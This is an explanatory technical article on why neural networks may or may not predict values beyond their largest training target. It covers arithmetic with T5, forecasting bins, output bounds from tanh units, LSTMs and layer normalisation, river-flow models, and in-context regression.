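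The end symbol does not explain every such failure. In *Investigating the Limitations of Transformers with Simple Arithmetic Tasks*, Nogueira, Jiang and Lin (2021) trained T5, a language model pretrained on text, to label each digit with its power of ten. In this format, 832 becomes "8 10e2 3 10e1 2 10e0". They trained one version on numbers with up to 30 digits and tested it on 60-digit numbers. It began with the label 10e60, continued correctly down to 10e38, jumped to 10e27 and then continued correctly to 10e0. It skipped ten digits in the middle but put the end symbol in the right place.

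The skipped digits made the answer wrong, but it was still far outside the target range. Its first label was correct and put it about 30 orders of magnitude above the largest sum in the arithmetic training. T5's pretraining text may have included larger numbers, and T5 may build labels such as 10e60 from smaller pieces it had already learned. That would fit the evidence from Xu and colleagues, since in both cases a network could assemble a new number from learned parts.

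The order of the digits mattered too. Nogueira and colleagues trained several sizes of T5 on numbers of up to 50 digits and tested them on 60-digit sums.

| Parameters | First digit first | Last digit first |
|---|---|---|
| 60 million | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| 220 million | 86.2% | 0.0% |
| 770 million | 44.2% | 0.3% |
| 3 billion | 98.8% | 97.4% |

The 220-million- and 770-million-parameter versions did worse on longer sums when they wrote the last digit first, even though that order should make carrying easier. Nogueira and colleagues suspect that the end symbol is the cause. A network that writes the largest place last may stop at the largest place that appeared in training, while one that writes it first has to set the answer's length at the start. The largest model did well in both orders, so stopping early is not inevitable.

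During training, accuracy on longer numbers also began to fall, while accuracy on familiar lengths stayed at 100%. This would happen if training kept lowering the probability of unseen symbols, but Nogueira and colleagues could not find the cause, and the timing varied widely between runs. More data did not help either. The 770-million-parameter model, trained on up to 30 digits, scored between 20% and 50% on 60-digit numbers whether it had 100,000 examples or 10 million.

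### Models that choose among fixed bins

A network that writes digits can in principle write any number, given enough digits. Some forecasting models have used symbols in a way that rules this out. Chronos, which researchers at Amazon introduced in 2024, divides the range of possible values into intervals, or bins, and treats each bin as a symbol. According to *Re(Visiting) Time Series Foundation Models in Finance* (2025), the model first divides every value by s, the average absolute value of the series it has to continue. The model, which is trained with cross-entropy, then predicts the next bin and multiplies that bin's centre by s to convert it back into a number.

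With the default settings, the bin centres run from about −15s to 15s, where s is the average absolute value of the series so far. If s is 100, no forecast can exceed about 1500, because the list has no symbol for anything higher. This limit scales with s, so it has no fixed relation to the largest value in the training data.

A fast-growing series can reach the limit quickly. If a value has doubled at each of 40 steps, the latest value is already about 20 times the average, and the next will be about 40 times. Chronos assigns both to its top bin. It bins training targets the same way, so a network that predicts the top bin gets the lowest possible loss even if the true value is far above it. Here the loss really doesn't depend on how far the true value is above the limit, but only because all such values share a bin.

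*Pretrained Time-Series Foundation Models for Financial Return Forecasting* (2026) links some of the model's errors on volatile days to forecasts of extreme returns collapsing onto the centres of coarse bins. The paper gives the same explanation for Chronos-2, a later version, but that model does not use bins.

Amazon's newer models have dropped this method. *Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction* (2026) says that the intermediate version, Chronos-Bolt, directly outputs several quantiles, which are values that the outcome should fall below with stated probabilities. Ansari, Shchur and colleagues (2026) use the same kind of output for the current model in *Chronos-2*, with quantiles from 1% to 99%. These quantiles are real numbers, so they aren't limited to a list of bins.

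Other forecasting models still use discrete codes. *Kronos* (2025) presents a model for financial markets that turns values into codes with methods developed for images. It also describes TOTEM, which learns its codes from data instead of spacing bins evenly. A finite list of codes can represent only a finite number of outputs of a given length, so there is still a largest output before any rescaling, although learning the codes changes what it is.

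## Does the loss argument hold for networks that output real numbers?

A network that outputs a real number has no unused symbols for training to suppress. It computes 2000 + 2000 with the same weights as 1000 + 1000, and it has no separate score for 4000 that earlier examples could have lowered. Fujisawa and Kanai made the loss argument about networks that write digits, but their wording, "predicting numbers" outside the range, also covers networks that output real numbers. Part of the argument can be proved for squared error.

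### The argument step by step

Let m and M be the smallest and largest training targets. Spelled out, the argument runs as follows.

1. The training loss depends only on the network's outputs at the training inputs.
2. Clipping those outputs, which means replacing any output above M with M and any output below m with m, never raises the squared error.
3. Going outside the target range therefore never lowers the training loss.
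4. So the trained network stays inside the target range for every input.

Step 1 is true by the definition of the loss. For step 2, take an example with target y and suppose the output f(x) is above M. Since y is at most M,

f(x) − y > M − y ≥ 0, and so (f(x) − y)² > (M − y)²

The same reasoning with the signs reversed covers outputs below m, and clipping leaves all other outputs unchanged. For example, if the largest target is 3000, an output of 3200 for a target of 2900 has a loss of 90,000, and clipping the output to 3000 reduces the loss to 10,000. Step 3 then follows.

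Step 4 does not follow, because the first three steps are about training inputs and the conclusion is about all inputs. The pair 2000 + 2000 is not in the training set, so no answer to it changes the loss, and neither 4000 nor 3000 is rewarded or penalized. If the lack of reward ruled out 4000, it would also rule out 3000, and by the same reasoning the network would never stay in the range on new inputs.

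### Two functions with zero loss

A straight line and a clipped one can fit the training data equally well, like the plain and capped sums in the addition task. If the task is to learn y = x from inputs between −1 and 1, the line f(x) = x has zero loss, and so does a clipped line that matches it in that range but stays at 1 for larger inputs and at −1 for smaller ones. At x = 5, the straight line gives 5 and the clipped line gives 1.

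A very small network can represent either function. Many networks use units called ReLUs, which return their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Two of them are enough for each function:

line: ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)

clipped line: −1 + ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x − 1)

Gradient descent, however, has trouble producing the clipped line. The line's bend at x = 1 comes from the unit ReLU(x − 1), which is zero for every training input. Changing that unit's weights slightly doesn't affect the training outputs, so the slope of the loss with respect to those weights is zero and training cannot adjust them. A bend at x = 1 would have to come from the random initial weights, or from a unit whose corner moved to the edge of the data during training.

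*Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) proves by construction that some parameter settings can minimise a network's training loss and still give arbitrarily large outputs away from the training data, even when the network contains layer normalisation. Minimising the loss therefore does not by itself limit those outputs.

Trained networks can show the same ambiguity. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* compares two models of a sine curve that differed only in how the researchers had transformed the inputs. Their training losses were indistinguishable, but they continued the curve differently outside the training interval. Any guarantee outside the data requires an assumption about the true function. *Into the danger zone* (2026) derives such guarantees, and the distance over which they hold depends on how regular the function is. It also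 notes that trained networks often extrapolate well much further than pessimistic guarantees suggest.

### Networks that continue in straight lines

For some networks, the inductive bias that decides between the two functions is well understood. In *Neural Networks Fail to Learn Periodic Functions and How to Fix It*, Ziyin, Hartwig and Ueda (2020) prove that the output of a feedforward ReLU network approaches a straight line as the input moves away from zero in any fixed direction. The output approaches a constant if the units instead use tanh, an S-shaped function with values between −1 and 1. Both results hold for any weights.

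A straight line can be flat, though, and the clipped line is flat beyond the data, so ruling out clipping requires knowing which line training produces. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) studied this for ReLU networks trained with squared error in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*. Their theorem covers an idealised network with two layers, infinite width, suitably scaled random initial weights and infinitely small training steps. Far out in any direction, the network's output changes at an almost constant rate, and the deviation from that rate shrinks in inverse proportion to the distance.

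They also tested ordinary networks, using more than 2,000 combinations of dataset and training settings. For each combination, they fitted a straight line to the predictions along each of 5,000 random directions, from the edge of the data to ten times the training range beyond it. They report in the main text that R² was always above 0.99, but in the appendix that it was above 0.99 in more than 96% of the results. Either way, most networks' predictions became nearly linear as soon as the inputs moved outside the data.

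A prediction that continues in a straight line with a nonzero slope eventually leaves the target range, whether or not it is correct. Xu, Zhang and colleagues found that the networks extrapolated well on linear functions but usually failed on squares, cosines and square roots, because these curves do not continue in straight lines. The training inputs went up to 5 or 10 in each direction, and the test inputs went up to 20 or 50.

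Success on a linear function also depends on where the training inputs lie. A second theorem, for the same idealised network, shows that it learns the correct line everywhere if there is enough data and the training inputs surround zero, meaning that some lie in every direction from it. Inputs from −1 to 1 meet this condition, so the network would output 5 at x = 5. A related result shows that the two examples x = 1 and x = −1 are enough.

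The addition data from 500 to 1500 do not meet the condition, because both numbers are always positive. In the experiments, errors were much larger when the training inputs covered only some directions. Subtracting 1000 from each number and 2000 from each sum would fix this. The training square would then run from −500 to 500 in both inputs, and the targets would still be the sums of the inputs. The theorem would then apply, and the idealised network would return 4000 for 2000 + 2000.

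### Outputs without a limit

Ziomek and colleagues use the known result that the prediction of such an idealised network, averaged over its random initial state, is a weighted sum of the training targets, like that of a random forest or a linear regression. The weights come from the neural tangent kernel, a function that measures how much a training step on one input changes the output at another. As in linear regression, the weights can be negative and can grow with the size of the input.

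Suppose the only training examples are x = 1 with target 1 and x = −1 with target −1. With the kernel that Xu, Zhang and colleagues derive for a two-layer ReLU network, the weights on these targets at x = 5 are 5 and 0, so the prediction is 5 × 1 + 0 × (−1) = 5. At x = 100, the first weight and the prediction are both 100.

Ziomek and colleagues prove that for some finite training sets, the average output of an infinitely wide network without layer normalisation has no upper limit in size. The result covers fully connected networks with ReLU and similar units. The inputs in the training set used for the proof all lie in broadly similar directions from zero, as the addition pairs do.

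They then trained ordinary networks with two hidden layers of 128 units on a line, a parabola and a sine wave. Without layer normalisation, the outputs continued the trend at the edge of the data and kept growing. Adding a single layer normalisation made them level off. The sine wave result counts most against the loss argument, because the networks without layer normalisation left the target range even though every correct answer was inside it.

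### The same task with different units

The loss argument can be tested by keeping the loss and the targets fixed and changing only the activation function, the function each unit applies to its total input. Trask, Hill and colleagues (2018) did this in *Neural Arithmetic Logic Units* with the identity function, where the correct output is the input. They used squared error to train networks with three hidden layers of eight units on numbers from −5 to 5, then tested them on whole numbers from −1000 to 1000. The table gives the average absolute error over 100 networks for each activation function.

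| Activation function | Average error |
|---|---|
| Hardtanh (cut off at −1 and 1) | 495.5 |
| ReLU6 (a ReLU cut off at 6) | 494.6 |
| Tanh | 493.7 |
| Sigmoid | 493.2 |
| ELU | 142.8 |
| ReLU | 83.6 |
| PReLU (a ReLU with a learned slope below zero) | 14.7 |
| None | below 0.0001 |

Always answering 0 would give an average error of about 500. A network whose outputs stayed within the target range could get that down to about 495 at best, by returning 5 for every number above 5 and −5 for every number below −5. Every kind of network in the table except Hardtanh had a lower average error than that, so at least some of their outputs must have left the range.

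The tanh and sigmoid networks exceeded the training range only slightly. An output that levelled off at 7 and −7 would have an average error of about 493. The ReLU networks went much further. If their errors grew in proportion to the input, their average error of 83.6 means they were off by about 17%, for example by returning 830 for 1000. Trask and colleagues count all the networks with nonlinear units as failures, which is fair if the aim is to return the right number. But returning 830 when the largest training target was 5 is a very different failure from returning 5.

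The same contrast appeared when they trained networks to add two sums drawn from a list of 100 numbers. Beyond the training range, the ReLU networks added almost perfectly, with a mean squared error of about 0.02, compared with about 52 for the tanh networks and 121 for an untrained network.

Even when a network's units make its output level off, it may not level off at the largest target. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) trained three networks on y = x² for inputs from −3 to 3, where the largest target is 9.

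- The ReLU network continued at roughly the slope it had at the edge. The corresponding straight line, 6x − 9, reaches 27 at x = 6, where the correct answer is 36.
- The sigmoid network levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other, more than twice the largest target. These levels depend on which units are still active far from zero and on their output weights.
- The third network used GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that is common in transformers. A single GELU unit grows on one side and is flat on the other, but the network combined units facing both ways and grew on both sides. At x = 200 it returned about 1,100, far below the correct 40,000 but far above 9.

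The outputs of 14 out of 15 further GELU networks also grew on both sides. All three fits were poor outside the data, but none stopped at the edge of the target range. A network can therefore fail to extrapolate a curve and still output values above the largest target.

### Networks built for arithmetic

If inductive bias determines what a network does outside its training data, changing the network's design should help it produce outputs beyond the range of its training targets. Trask and colleagues proposed two units to do this. The neural accumulator, or NAC, adds and subtracts its inputs without applying an activation function to the result. Each weight is the product of a tanh and a sigmoid, which keeps it between −1 and 1 and pushes it toward −1, 0 or 1. The neural arithmetic logic unit, or NALU, adds a second path that multiplies and divides by adding and subtracting logarithms. A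 learned gate mixes the results of the two paths.

In one of their experiments, they trained an agent to reach a square on a grid at a requested time, between 5 and 12 steps after the start. When the requested time was later than 12, the agent still arrived at step 12, as the loss argument would predict. After they added a NAC to the part that processed the request, the agent performed well for times up to 19, but for times above 20 it never arrived. Both agents had the same training times and rewards, so these cannot explain why only the first agent kept arriving at step 12 when asked to arrive later.

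The units were less reliable than the first results suggested. In *Measuring Arithmetic Extrapolation Performance*, Madsen and Johansen (2019) trained each model from 100 random starting points on inputs between 1 and 2, then tested it on inputs between 2 and 6. They counted a run as successful only if its error was almost zero. For multiplication and division, the NAC column shows results for a version of the NAC that works with logarithms.

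| Operation | NALU | NAC | Ordinary linear layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 14% | 100% | 100% |
| Subtraction | 14% | 100% | 7% |
| Multiplication | 0% | 31% | not tested |
| Division | 0% | 0% | not tested |

In the follow-up paper *Neural Arithmetic Units*, Madsen and Johansen (2020) traced some of these failures to the gate, which settled on addition or multiplication almost at random. Dividing by a number close to zero also makes the output explode during training. They replaced the NALU with separate units for addition and multiplication and left division out. On one test function that combined both operations, their multiplication unit succeeded in 94% of runs, compared with 26% for the NALU.

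*A Primer for Neural Arithmetic Logic Modules* (2021) compared the main designs on nine training ranges, with only two inputs and one operation at a time. The new addition unit solved addition and subtraction on every range, but no design solved division on all of them. When eight irrelevant inputs were added, the addition unit failed at addition on some ranges, including 1.1 to 1.2. *The Domain Mixed Unit* (Curry, 2025) reports success in all 900 runs across the four operations, but Curry had fixed in advance how the inputs were combined, so the network learned only two gate values. When the network also had to learn how to combine the inputs, it succeeded far less often.

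Most of these failures occurred because training did not find exact weights, so they are little evidence about whether outputs have a ceiling. Ordinary linear layers have no ceiling, yet they failed at subtraction in 93% of runs. The successes matter more for the loss argument, because the addition units gave nearly exact answers outside the training range even though no such answer had ever lowered their training loss. They could do so because a layer that only adds and subtracts cannot represent a clipped sum.

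### When the best guess is an average

Rocha and colleagues limit their claim about straight-line growth to regression networks with unbounded outputs and no normalisation. The outputs of other networks, especially those with high-dimensional inputs such as images, tend towards a constant as the inputs become less familiar. This constant is close to the optimal constant solution, which is the single output that would minimise the training loss if the network had to ignore its input. A stronger version of the loss argument can help explain this behaviour.

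Suppose a network must give one output, c, when the correct answer, Y, is uncertain and has mean μ. The expected squared error is

variance of Y + (c − μ)²

The variance does not depend on c, so the best output is μ. If every plausible answer lies in the target range, μ must lie there too.

If some of the addition examples had both numbers blanked out, training would teach the network to answer a blank input with about 2000, because that is the mean target. A new input that produced similar internal values would then get a similar answer, even if the correct sum was 4000. Without such examples, the network may still learn a default answer, for instance through the constant terms in its layers, but the loss does not ensure that it gives this answer for unfamiliar inputs.

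An unfamiliar input can still be informative. Suppose a network has learned to add but can use only the first number, and the second is 1000 on average. Its best estimate of the sum is 2400 when the first number is 1400, which is within the target range, but 3500 when the first number is 2500, which is outside it. The repaired argument therefore applies only to inputs the network cannot use, not to all inputs larger than those in training. For those unusable inputs, it also predicts an output near the middle of the range, so it would not explain an output that stops at 3000.

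Even a method that averages over plausible answers can predict values outside the target range, because the result depends on which answers it treats as plausible. A Gaussian process, for example, starts with a prior, which assigns plausibility to different functions, and updates it with the training data. According to *Uncertainty-Aware Extrapolation in Bayesian Oblique Trees* (2026), its prediction far from the data approaches the mean of the prior. The prediction therefore ends up in the target range if that mean is the average training target, but it can end up outside the range if the prior has a different mean.

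On average, the infinitely wide networks that Ziomek and colleagues studied make the same predictions as a Gaussian process whose prior comes from the neural tangent kernel. For ReLU networks without normalisation, this prior favours functions that keep growing, so the average of the plausible answers at x = 5 can be 5. Averaging keeps the output in the target range only if the network's inductive bias makes answers outside that range implausible.

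A different loss can provide some information about the function beyond the training inputs. *Extrapolation across Phase Transitions with Polynomial and Kernel Regression* (2026) describes a method by Shen and Meinshausen that fits the whole distribution of targets at each input instead of only the mean. If the true function always rises or always falls, fitting the distribution constrains the predictions just beyond the training inputs.

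## Which parts of a network put a limit on its output?

A network of ReLU units can return numbers of any size, but many networks contain parts that prevent this. Sigmoid and tanh units, LSTMs and layer normalisation can all create a hard bound, which is a limit on the output that follows from the network's structure and weights and holds for every input. Anyone with the trained weights can calculate this limit and compare it with the largest training target.

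### Sigmoid and tanh units

In most networks that return a real number, the last step is a linear output layer, a weighted sum of the values from the layer before plus a constant:

f(x) = c + w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ

If the h's come from tanh units, each lies between −1 and 1. The term w₁h₁ can then never exceed |w₁|, the size of the weight without its sign. Adding up the largest possible terms gives

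f(x) ≤ c + |w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|

Suppose a network's output is a bias c plus a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's values, h. If that layer uses tanh units, each h is between -1 and 1, so the output can't go above c plus the sum of the weights' absolute values, or below c minus that sum. Sigmoid units return values between 0 and 1, so a term with a negative weight is at most zero, and the upper limit is c plus the sum of the positive weights. Earlier layers can't change either limit, because they only change the values of h within their range.

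Suppose a network for the addition task has c = 2000 and four tanh units with output weights of 600, −400, 300 and 200. Its outputs must lie between 500 and 3500. This calculation doesn't use the largest target, 3000. With smaller weights, the same network could have an upper limit of 2500 and be unable to fit some of its training examples.

An output can also level off far below its limit. The function 3 tanh(x) − 2 tanh(x − 4) has an upper limit of 5 and comes close to it at x = 2, where it returns 4.82. For large x, both units approach 1 and the output falls toward 3 − 2 = 1. The output gets near its upper limit only when every unit is near the end of its range that raises the output, and a large input does not ensure that.

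Hsieh (2020), in *Improving predictions by nonlinear regression models from outlying input data*, compared sigmoid units with Gaussian units, which output almost zero far from their centre, and softplus units, a smooth relative of the ReLU. Hsieh fitted 100 networks of each kind to the same 100 noisy points from the curve y = x + 0.2x² and averaged their predictions. As in the experiments by Trask and colleagues, only the units differed. The three averages were very similar within the range of the data but quite different outside it. Far from the data, the predictions of networks with sigmoid units level off, those with Gaussian units return to zero, and those with softplus units continue in a straight line.

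### LSTMs

A long short-term memory network, or LSTM, processes a sequence one step at a time, such as the weather on each day of the past year. It keeps a set of stored numbers, called cell states, and updates each of them at every step:

new c = f × old c + i × g

h = o × tanh(new c)

Here g is the new information, a tanh of the current input and the previous h's. The other three letters stand for gates, which lie between 0 and 1 because they are sigmoids. The forget gate f sets how much of the old cell state remains, the input gate i sets how much new information enters, and the output gate o scales the result.

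A cell state can grow over time. Each step adds at most 1 to its size, so after 365 steps it could be close to 365. But the tanh in the second line brings it back to between −1 and 1, and the output gate can only shrink it further. Every hidden value h therefore lies between −1 and 1, just like the output of a tanh unit. Kratzert, Gauch and colleagues (2024), in *Never train a Long Short-Term Memory (LSTM) network on a single basin*, use this to derive the largest value that an LSTM with a linear output layer can predict:

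limit = b + |W₁| + |W₂| + … + |Wₙ|

The W's are the output weights and b is the constant. Researchers often rescale targets before training and then have to convert the limit back to the original units. Suppose an LSTM for river flow has 64 hidden values, output weights all of size 0.2, and b = 0. Its limit is 64 × 0.2 = 12.8 on the rescaled targets. If rescaling meant subtracting a mean of 3 mm per day and dividing by a standard deviation of 5 mm per day, the limit in the original units is 3 + 12.8 × 5 = 67 mm per day.

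### Layer normalisation

Layer normalisation takes a vector z of d numbers, subtracts their mean and divides by √(σ² + ε), where σ² is the variance of the numbers and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The squares of the resulting numbers add up to

dσ² / (σ² + ε) ≤ d

The normalised vector is therefore never longer than √d, however long z was. A linear output layer takes the dot product of this vector with its weight vector w and adds a constant b. A dot product is never larger than the product of the two lengths, so

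|f(x)| ≤ ‖w‖ × √d + |b|

where ‖w‖ is the length of w. With 256 dimensions, a weight vector of length 2 and no constant, the limit is 2 × 16 = 32. Making z a million times longer would not change this. In practice, layer normalisation also multiplies each number by a learned scale and adds a learned shift. The example uses a scale of 1 and a shift of 0, and a scale of 2 would double the limit to 64.

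The output gets close to 32 only if the normalised vector points in nearly the same direction as w. If its direction were random, the output would typically be about 2 in size, a sixteenth of the limit. As with tanh units, the limit alone isn't enough to predict where the output will level off.

*Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* (Naim, Bolte and Asher, 2025) proves that if a network computes its predictions by applying any continuous function to a final normalised vector, those predictions have a fixed limit. The result also covers RMSNorm, a common variant of layer normalisation that doesn't subtract the mean.

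### Normalisation inside the network

Transformers normalise their internal vectors many times, but normalisation inside the network does not limit the output by itself. The reason is that transformers use residual connections, which add each block's result to the vector the block received:

new X = X + Φ(X)

In the usual design, normalisation happens inside Φ, so it limits what the block adds but leaves X itself alone. After L blocks, the vector is

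X₀ + Φ₁ + Φ₂ + … + Φ_L

where X₀ represents the original input. If larger inputs make X₀ longer, nothing in this sum stops the final vector from growing with it.

For example, suppose X₀ has a length of 10,000 and each of 12 blocks adds a vector no longer than 100. The final vector is then at least 8,800 long. If another input makes X₀ ten times longer, the final vector is at least 98,800 long, and a linear output layer can turn it into a correspondingly large prediction. A final normalisation shortens the whole sum to at most √d, which restores the limit. Removing the normalisation removes the hard bound, but Naim and colleagues found that this does not make the predictions correct.

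In a network without residual connections, normalisation in any layer is enough to limit the output. The later layers receive a vector of limited length, and because their weights are fixed, they can only produce outputs of limited size.

### A guarantee infinitely far from the data

These derivations take the trained weights as given. Minimising the training loss does not by itself limit a network's outputs, so a guarantee that covers every training set must also account for the training process.

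The main theorem of Ziomek and colleagues does this. It states that a single layer normalisation anywhere in the network keeps the output bounded even infinitely far from the training data. It makes several assumptions:

- The network is fully connected and infinitely wide, and it starts from random weights.
- Gradient descent on squared error runs until it converges.
- The units are ReLUs or similar. An extended version covers smooth units such as GELU.
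- The training examples are distinct enough for the equations that determine the prediction to have a unique solution.

The theorem concerns the average output over random starting weights, so an individual network could differ.

The proof uses the neural tangent kernel, which determines the weight each training target gets in a prediction. Layer normalisation stops the kernel from growing with the size of the input. If the normalisation comes straight after the first linear layer, the kernel depends only on a measure of similarity between two inputs that is close to the cosine of the angle between them. As an input moves away in a fixed direction, its similarity to each training input approaches a constant, so the weights approach constants, and so does the prediction.

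The theorem's limit can be far outside the target range. Let M be the size of the largest target, n the number of training examples, C the kernel's upper limit when an input is paired with itself, and λ the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel's matrix of training pairs, which is small when some examples are nearly redundant. A standard argument about kernels gives

|average output| ≤ M × √(Cn/λ)

Ziomek and colleagues give a different formula, n × √(CM/λ), which cannot be right in general. With one training example whose target is 100, and layer normalisation straight after the first linear layer, C equals λ and their formula gives a limit of 10, but the trained network returns 100 for that example. Their conclusion still holds, because the corrected limit is also finite. Since λ is never larger than C, the corrected limit is always at least M × √n, which for 100 examples is ten times the largest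 target.

Ziomek and colleagues also tested whether bounded outputs help with real data. From a set of 45,730 protein structures, they trained networks on those with a surface area below 20,000 square ångströms, then predicted a measure of structural similarity for the larger ones. Networks with layer normalisation reached an R² of 0.50 on the larger proteins, against 0.31 for a network without it and 0.27 for boosted trees. All had scored about 0.6 on smaller proteins. The network without normalisation made more extreme predictions, and its errors grew faster with protein size.

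In a second test, networks estimated people's ages from photographs, including photographs of people from ethnic groups absent from the training set. For those groups, every network with layer normalisation again did better than the one without. Both tests show that avoiding wild predictions can improve accuracy on unfamiliar inputs. But neither test's inputs were chosen for having correct answers outside the range of the training targets, so the results do not show whether the networks can predict values above the largest target.

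### A river model that cannot predict its own training floods

In *Unveiling the limits of deep learning models in hydrological extrapolation tasks* (2025), the calculated limit lies far below the largest training target. Baste, Klotz and colleagues trained five LSTMs, each with 64 hidden values, to predict daily river flow from the weather in 196 Swiss catchments. A catchment is the area of land that drains into a river at a given point. Dividing the river's flow by this area gives the flow in millimetres per day, the same unit as rainfall.

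The LSTMs did well on ordinary test data, with a median Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency (which works like R² for river flow) of 0.84. But the average limit calculated from their output weights was only 73 mm per day. The training data included 66 days with higher flows, up to 183 mm in a flood in August 2005.

So the limit cannot be a memorised maximum. The loss argument does not explain it either, because the trained networks could not predict values between 73 and 183 mm, even though doing so would have reduced the training loss on those 66 days.

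To test the LSTMs on extreme storms, Baste and colleagues chose 201 days of very heavy rain in 25 of the catchments. They replaced the recorded rain with amounts statistically estimated to occur once every 50, 100 or 300 years, spread over one, three or five days. The highest prediction was 60 mm per day, for a storm of 304 mm in one day. They then tried up to 1,000 mm per day for three and five days. Five days at 1,000 mm is more rain than any Swiss station has recorded in a year, but the predictions still did not exceed 60 mm per day.

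The gates help explain why the predictions stopped short of 73 mm. Reaching that limit would require each of the 64 hidden values to be at whichever end of its range raises the prediction. In the one-day storms, only about 41% to 75% of the cell states were close to saturation, and heavier rain barely changed this. Baste and colleagues found that in most of these storms the input gate filtered out the rain before it reached the cell states, or the forget gate discarded most of the stored information. An input gate is a sigmoid of a weighted sum, so more rain closes the gate if rain has a negative weight. Three-day storms saturated more cells because the rain had time to build up.

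The LSTMs' predicted flows levelled off as storms grew larger. In the three catchments with the highest predicted flows, rainfall rose by 39% between the 50-year and 300-year storms, but the predictions rose by only 6%. Hydrologists usually expect the share of rain that runs off to stay the same or increase in larger storms, because the ground becomes saturated.

### Letting the rain bypass the LSTM

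Baste and colleagues compared the LSTMs with a hybrid model, in which an LSTM sets the parameters of 16 copies of a simple physical model. Each copy tracks how much water enters, stays in and leaves a catchment. The hybrid has no fixed limit on its output. For the same three storms, its predictions rose by 51%, and its highest prediction was 144 mm per day.

The LSTM inside the hybrid also saturates, but this matters less because the LSTM only adjusts the physical model, while the rain goes directly into the water balance. This direct path resembles a residual connection, which lets a large input bypass the parts of a network that would limit it.

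These storms were invented, so there are no measured floods to check against, and the comparison shows how plausible the responses are rather than how accurate. The researchers changed only the rainfall and left temperature and other weather as recorded, which may have produced unrealistic combinations. The LSTMs had a slightly lower error than the hybrid on the same 201 days with their recorded rain, 1.08 against 1.22 mm per day.

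Larger networks and more varied data raised the LSTM's limit, but its highest predictions rose less than the limit did. All figures in the table are in millimetres per day.

| Model | Training data | Largest target | Calculated limit | Highest prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, 64 hidden values | Swiss | 183 | 73 | 60 |
| LSTM, 256 hidden values | Swiss | 183 | 120 | 75 |
| LSTM, 256 hidden values | Swiss and US | 299 | 194 | 110 |
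| Hybrid | Swiss | 183 | none | 144 |

Changing the LSTM's internal functions did not solve the problem. Softplus, which has no upper limit, made training unstable when it replaced the tanh that produces the hidden values. A newer variant with exponential input and forget gates had an even lower limit, about 66 mm.

Jankowfsky, Kumar and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic. In *Investigating the Upper Limit of ML-Based Stochastic Discharge Simulations*, they tested LSTMs on data from several thousand river gauges and report that the right scaling, training data and training strategy can raise the limit to physically reasonable values. Their conference abstract gives no figures.

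### Extremes left out of training

An earlier study seems to show the opposite. In *Deep learning rainfall–runoff predictions of extreme events*, Frame, Kratzert and colleagues (2022) trained an LSTM on US catchments using only years whose highest flow was of a size expected at least once every five years. They then tested it on years with rarer floods. The table shows median results for 498 catchments, with bias calculated over the highest 2% of flows.

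| Model | Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency | High-flow bias |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.81 | −17% |
| Mass-conserving LSTM | 0.77 | −24% |
| Sacramento model | 0.66 | −31% |
| US National Water Model | 0.67 | −20% |

The last two are traditional hydrological models, and the National Water Model had a slight advantage because its developers had tuned it on different years. The LSTM still did best on both measures, although all four models underestimated high flows.

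The two studies are compatible because they tested different things. Frame and colleagues withheld floods that were extreme for their own catchment, but they trained the LSTM on all the catchments together. A record flow in a dry catchment may be routine in a wet one, so many of the withheld floods could lie well inside the LSTM's overall target range and below its limit. Baste and colleagues used Swiss storms that pushed their LSTMs close to the highest values the networks could produce. They did not see pronounced flattening in catchments with little runoff, where predictions stayed far from the limit.

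Like the hybrid, the mass-conserving LSTM has to account for all the water that enters it, but it did worse than the ordinary LSTM on these floods. Conserving water alone therefore probably doesn't explain the hybrid's stronger response to extreme rain.

### How training sets the limit

The limit depends on the output weights, which training adjusts to reduce the loss. For squared error, the slope of the loss with respect to an output weight Wᵢ is −2(y − f)hᵢ, where y is the target, f is the prediction and hᵢ is the hidden value. When the network underestimates a flood, gradient descent moves the weights in the direction that raises the prediction. But the same weights also affect predictions on ordinary days. If the change makes those predictions too high, gradient descent on the ordinary days moves the weights back.

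Training may therefore do little to enlarge the weights beyond what is needed to fit common targets. In the Swiss data, days above 73 mm made up only about 0.01% of the total. This explanation is an inference, since neither Kratzert and colleagues nor Baste and colleagues measured how different days affected the weights.

Kratzert and colleagues trained one LSTM on 531 US catchments and compared it with 531 LSTMs trained on one catchment each. In the test period, only 10 observed flows were above the joint model's limit, while more than 6,000 were above the limits of the single-catchment models. They attribute this to the joint model's more varied targets, which they say led training to produce larger output weights. However, the joint model had 256 hidden values and the others had at most 32, so its limit was also a sum of many more weights.

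Baste and colleagues also trained LSTMs of the original size with a loss that gave extra weight to the largest error. The calculated limit rose from 73 to about 101 mm, but the highest predictions did not rise to match, and the median efficiency fell from 0.84 to 0.75. The new loss also left out an adjustment for differences between catchments, so the extra weight may not be the only cause of these changes.

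Squared error penalises large misses heavily, so rarity alone is not a complete explanation. Missing a flood by 110 mm adds as much to the squared error as missing 12,100 ordinary days by 1 mm each. The original loss reduced this effect by dividing each error by how much the flow in that catchment normally varies, which gives less weight to errors in rivers with large floods. Baste and colleagues also suggest other possible causes, including noisy measurements and a change in how water reaches the river during extreme floods, but their experiments could not separate these.

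## What happens when a transformer must infer a function from examples?

A transformer can learn to do regression from examples in its prompt, a task called in-context regression. The prompt lists pairs of numbers, x and f(x), and ends with a new input. The network must return the function's value at that input without any change to its weights.

Inferring a function from examples is a clean test because the prompt can fully determine the correct answer. If the function is a line and the prompt contains (1, 9) and (2, 18), the function must be f(x) = 9x, so f(100) must be 900. Least squares, the standard method for fitting a line, finds this function exactly. A transformer that had learned to do least squares could therefore give correct answers outside the range of its training targets.

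### Signs that transformers learn to regress

Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022) introduced this set-up in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*. Each function multiplied 20 input numbers by 20 weights and added the results. The transformer was trained on squared error for 500,000 steps, with 64 prompts per step and a new random function in each prompt. After 40 examples, its error was 0.0006, on a scale where always answering 0 gives an error of 1. Memorizing the training functions cannot explain this, because even the closest of those 32 million functions would have given an error of about 0.2.

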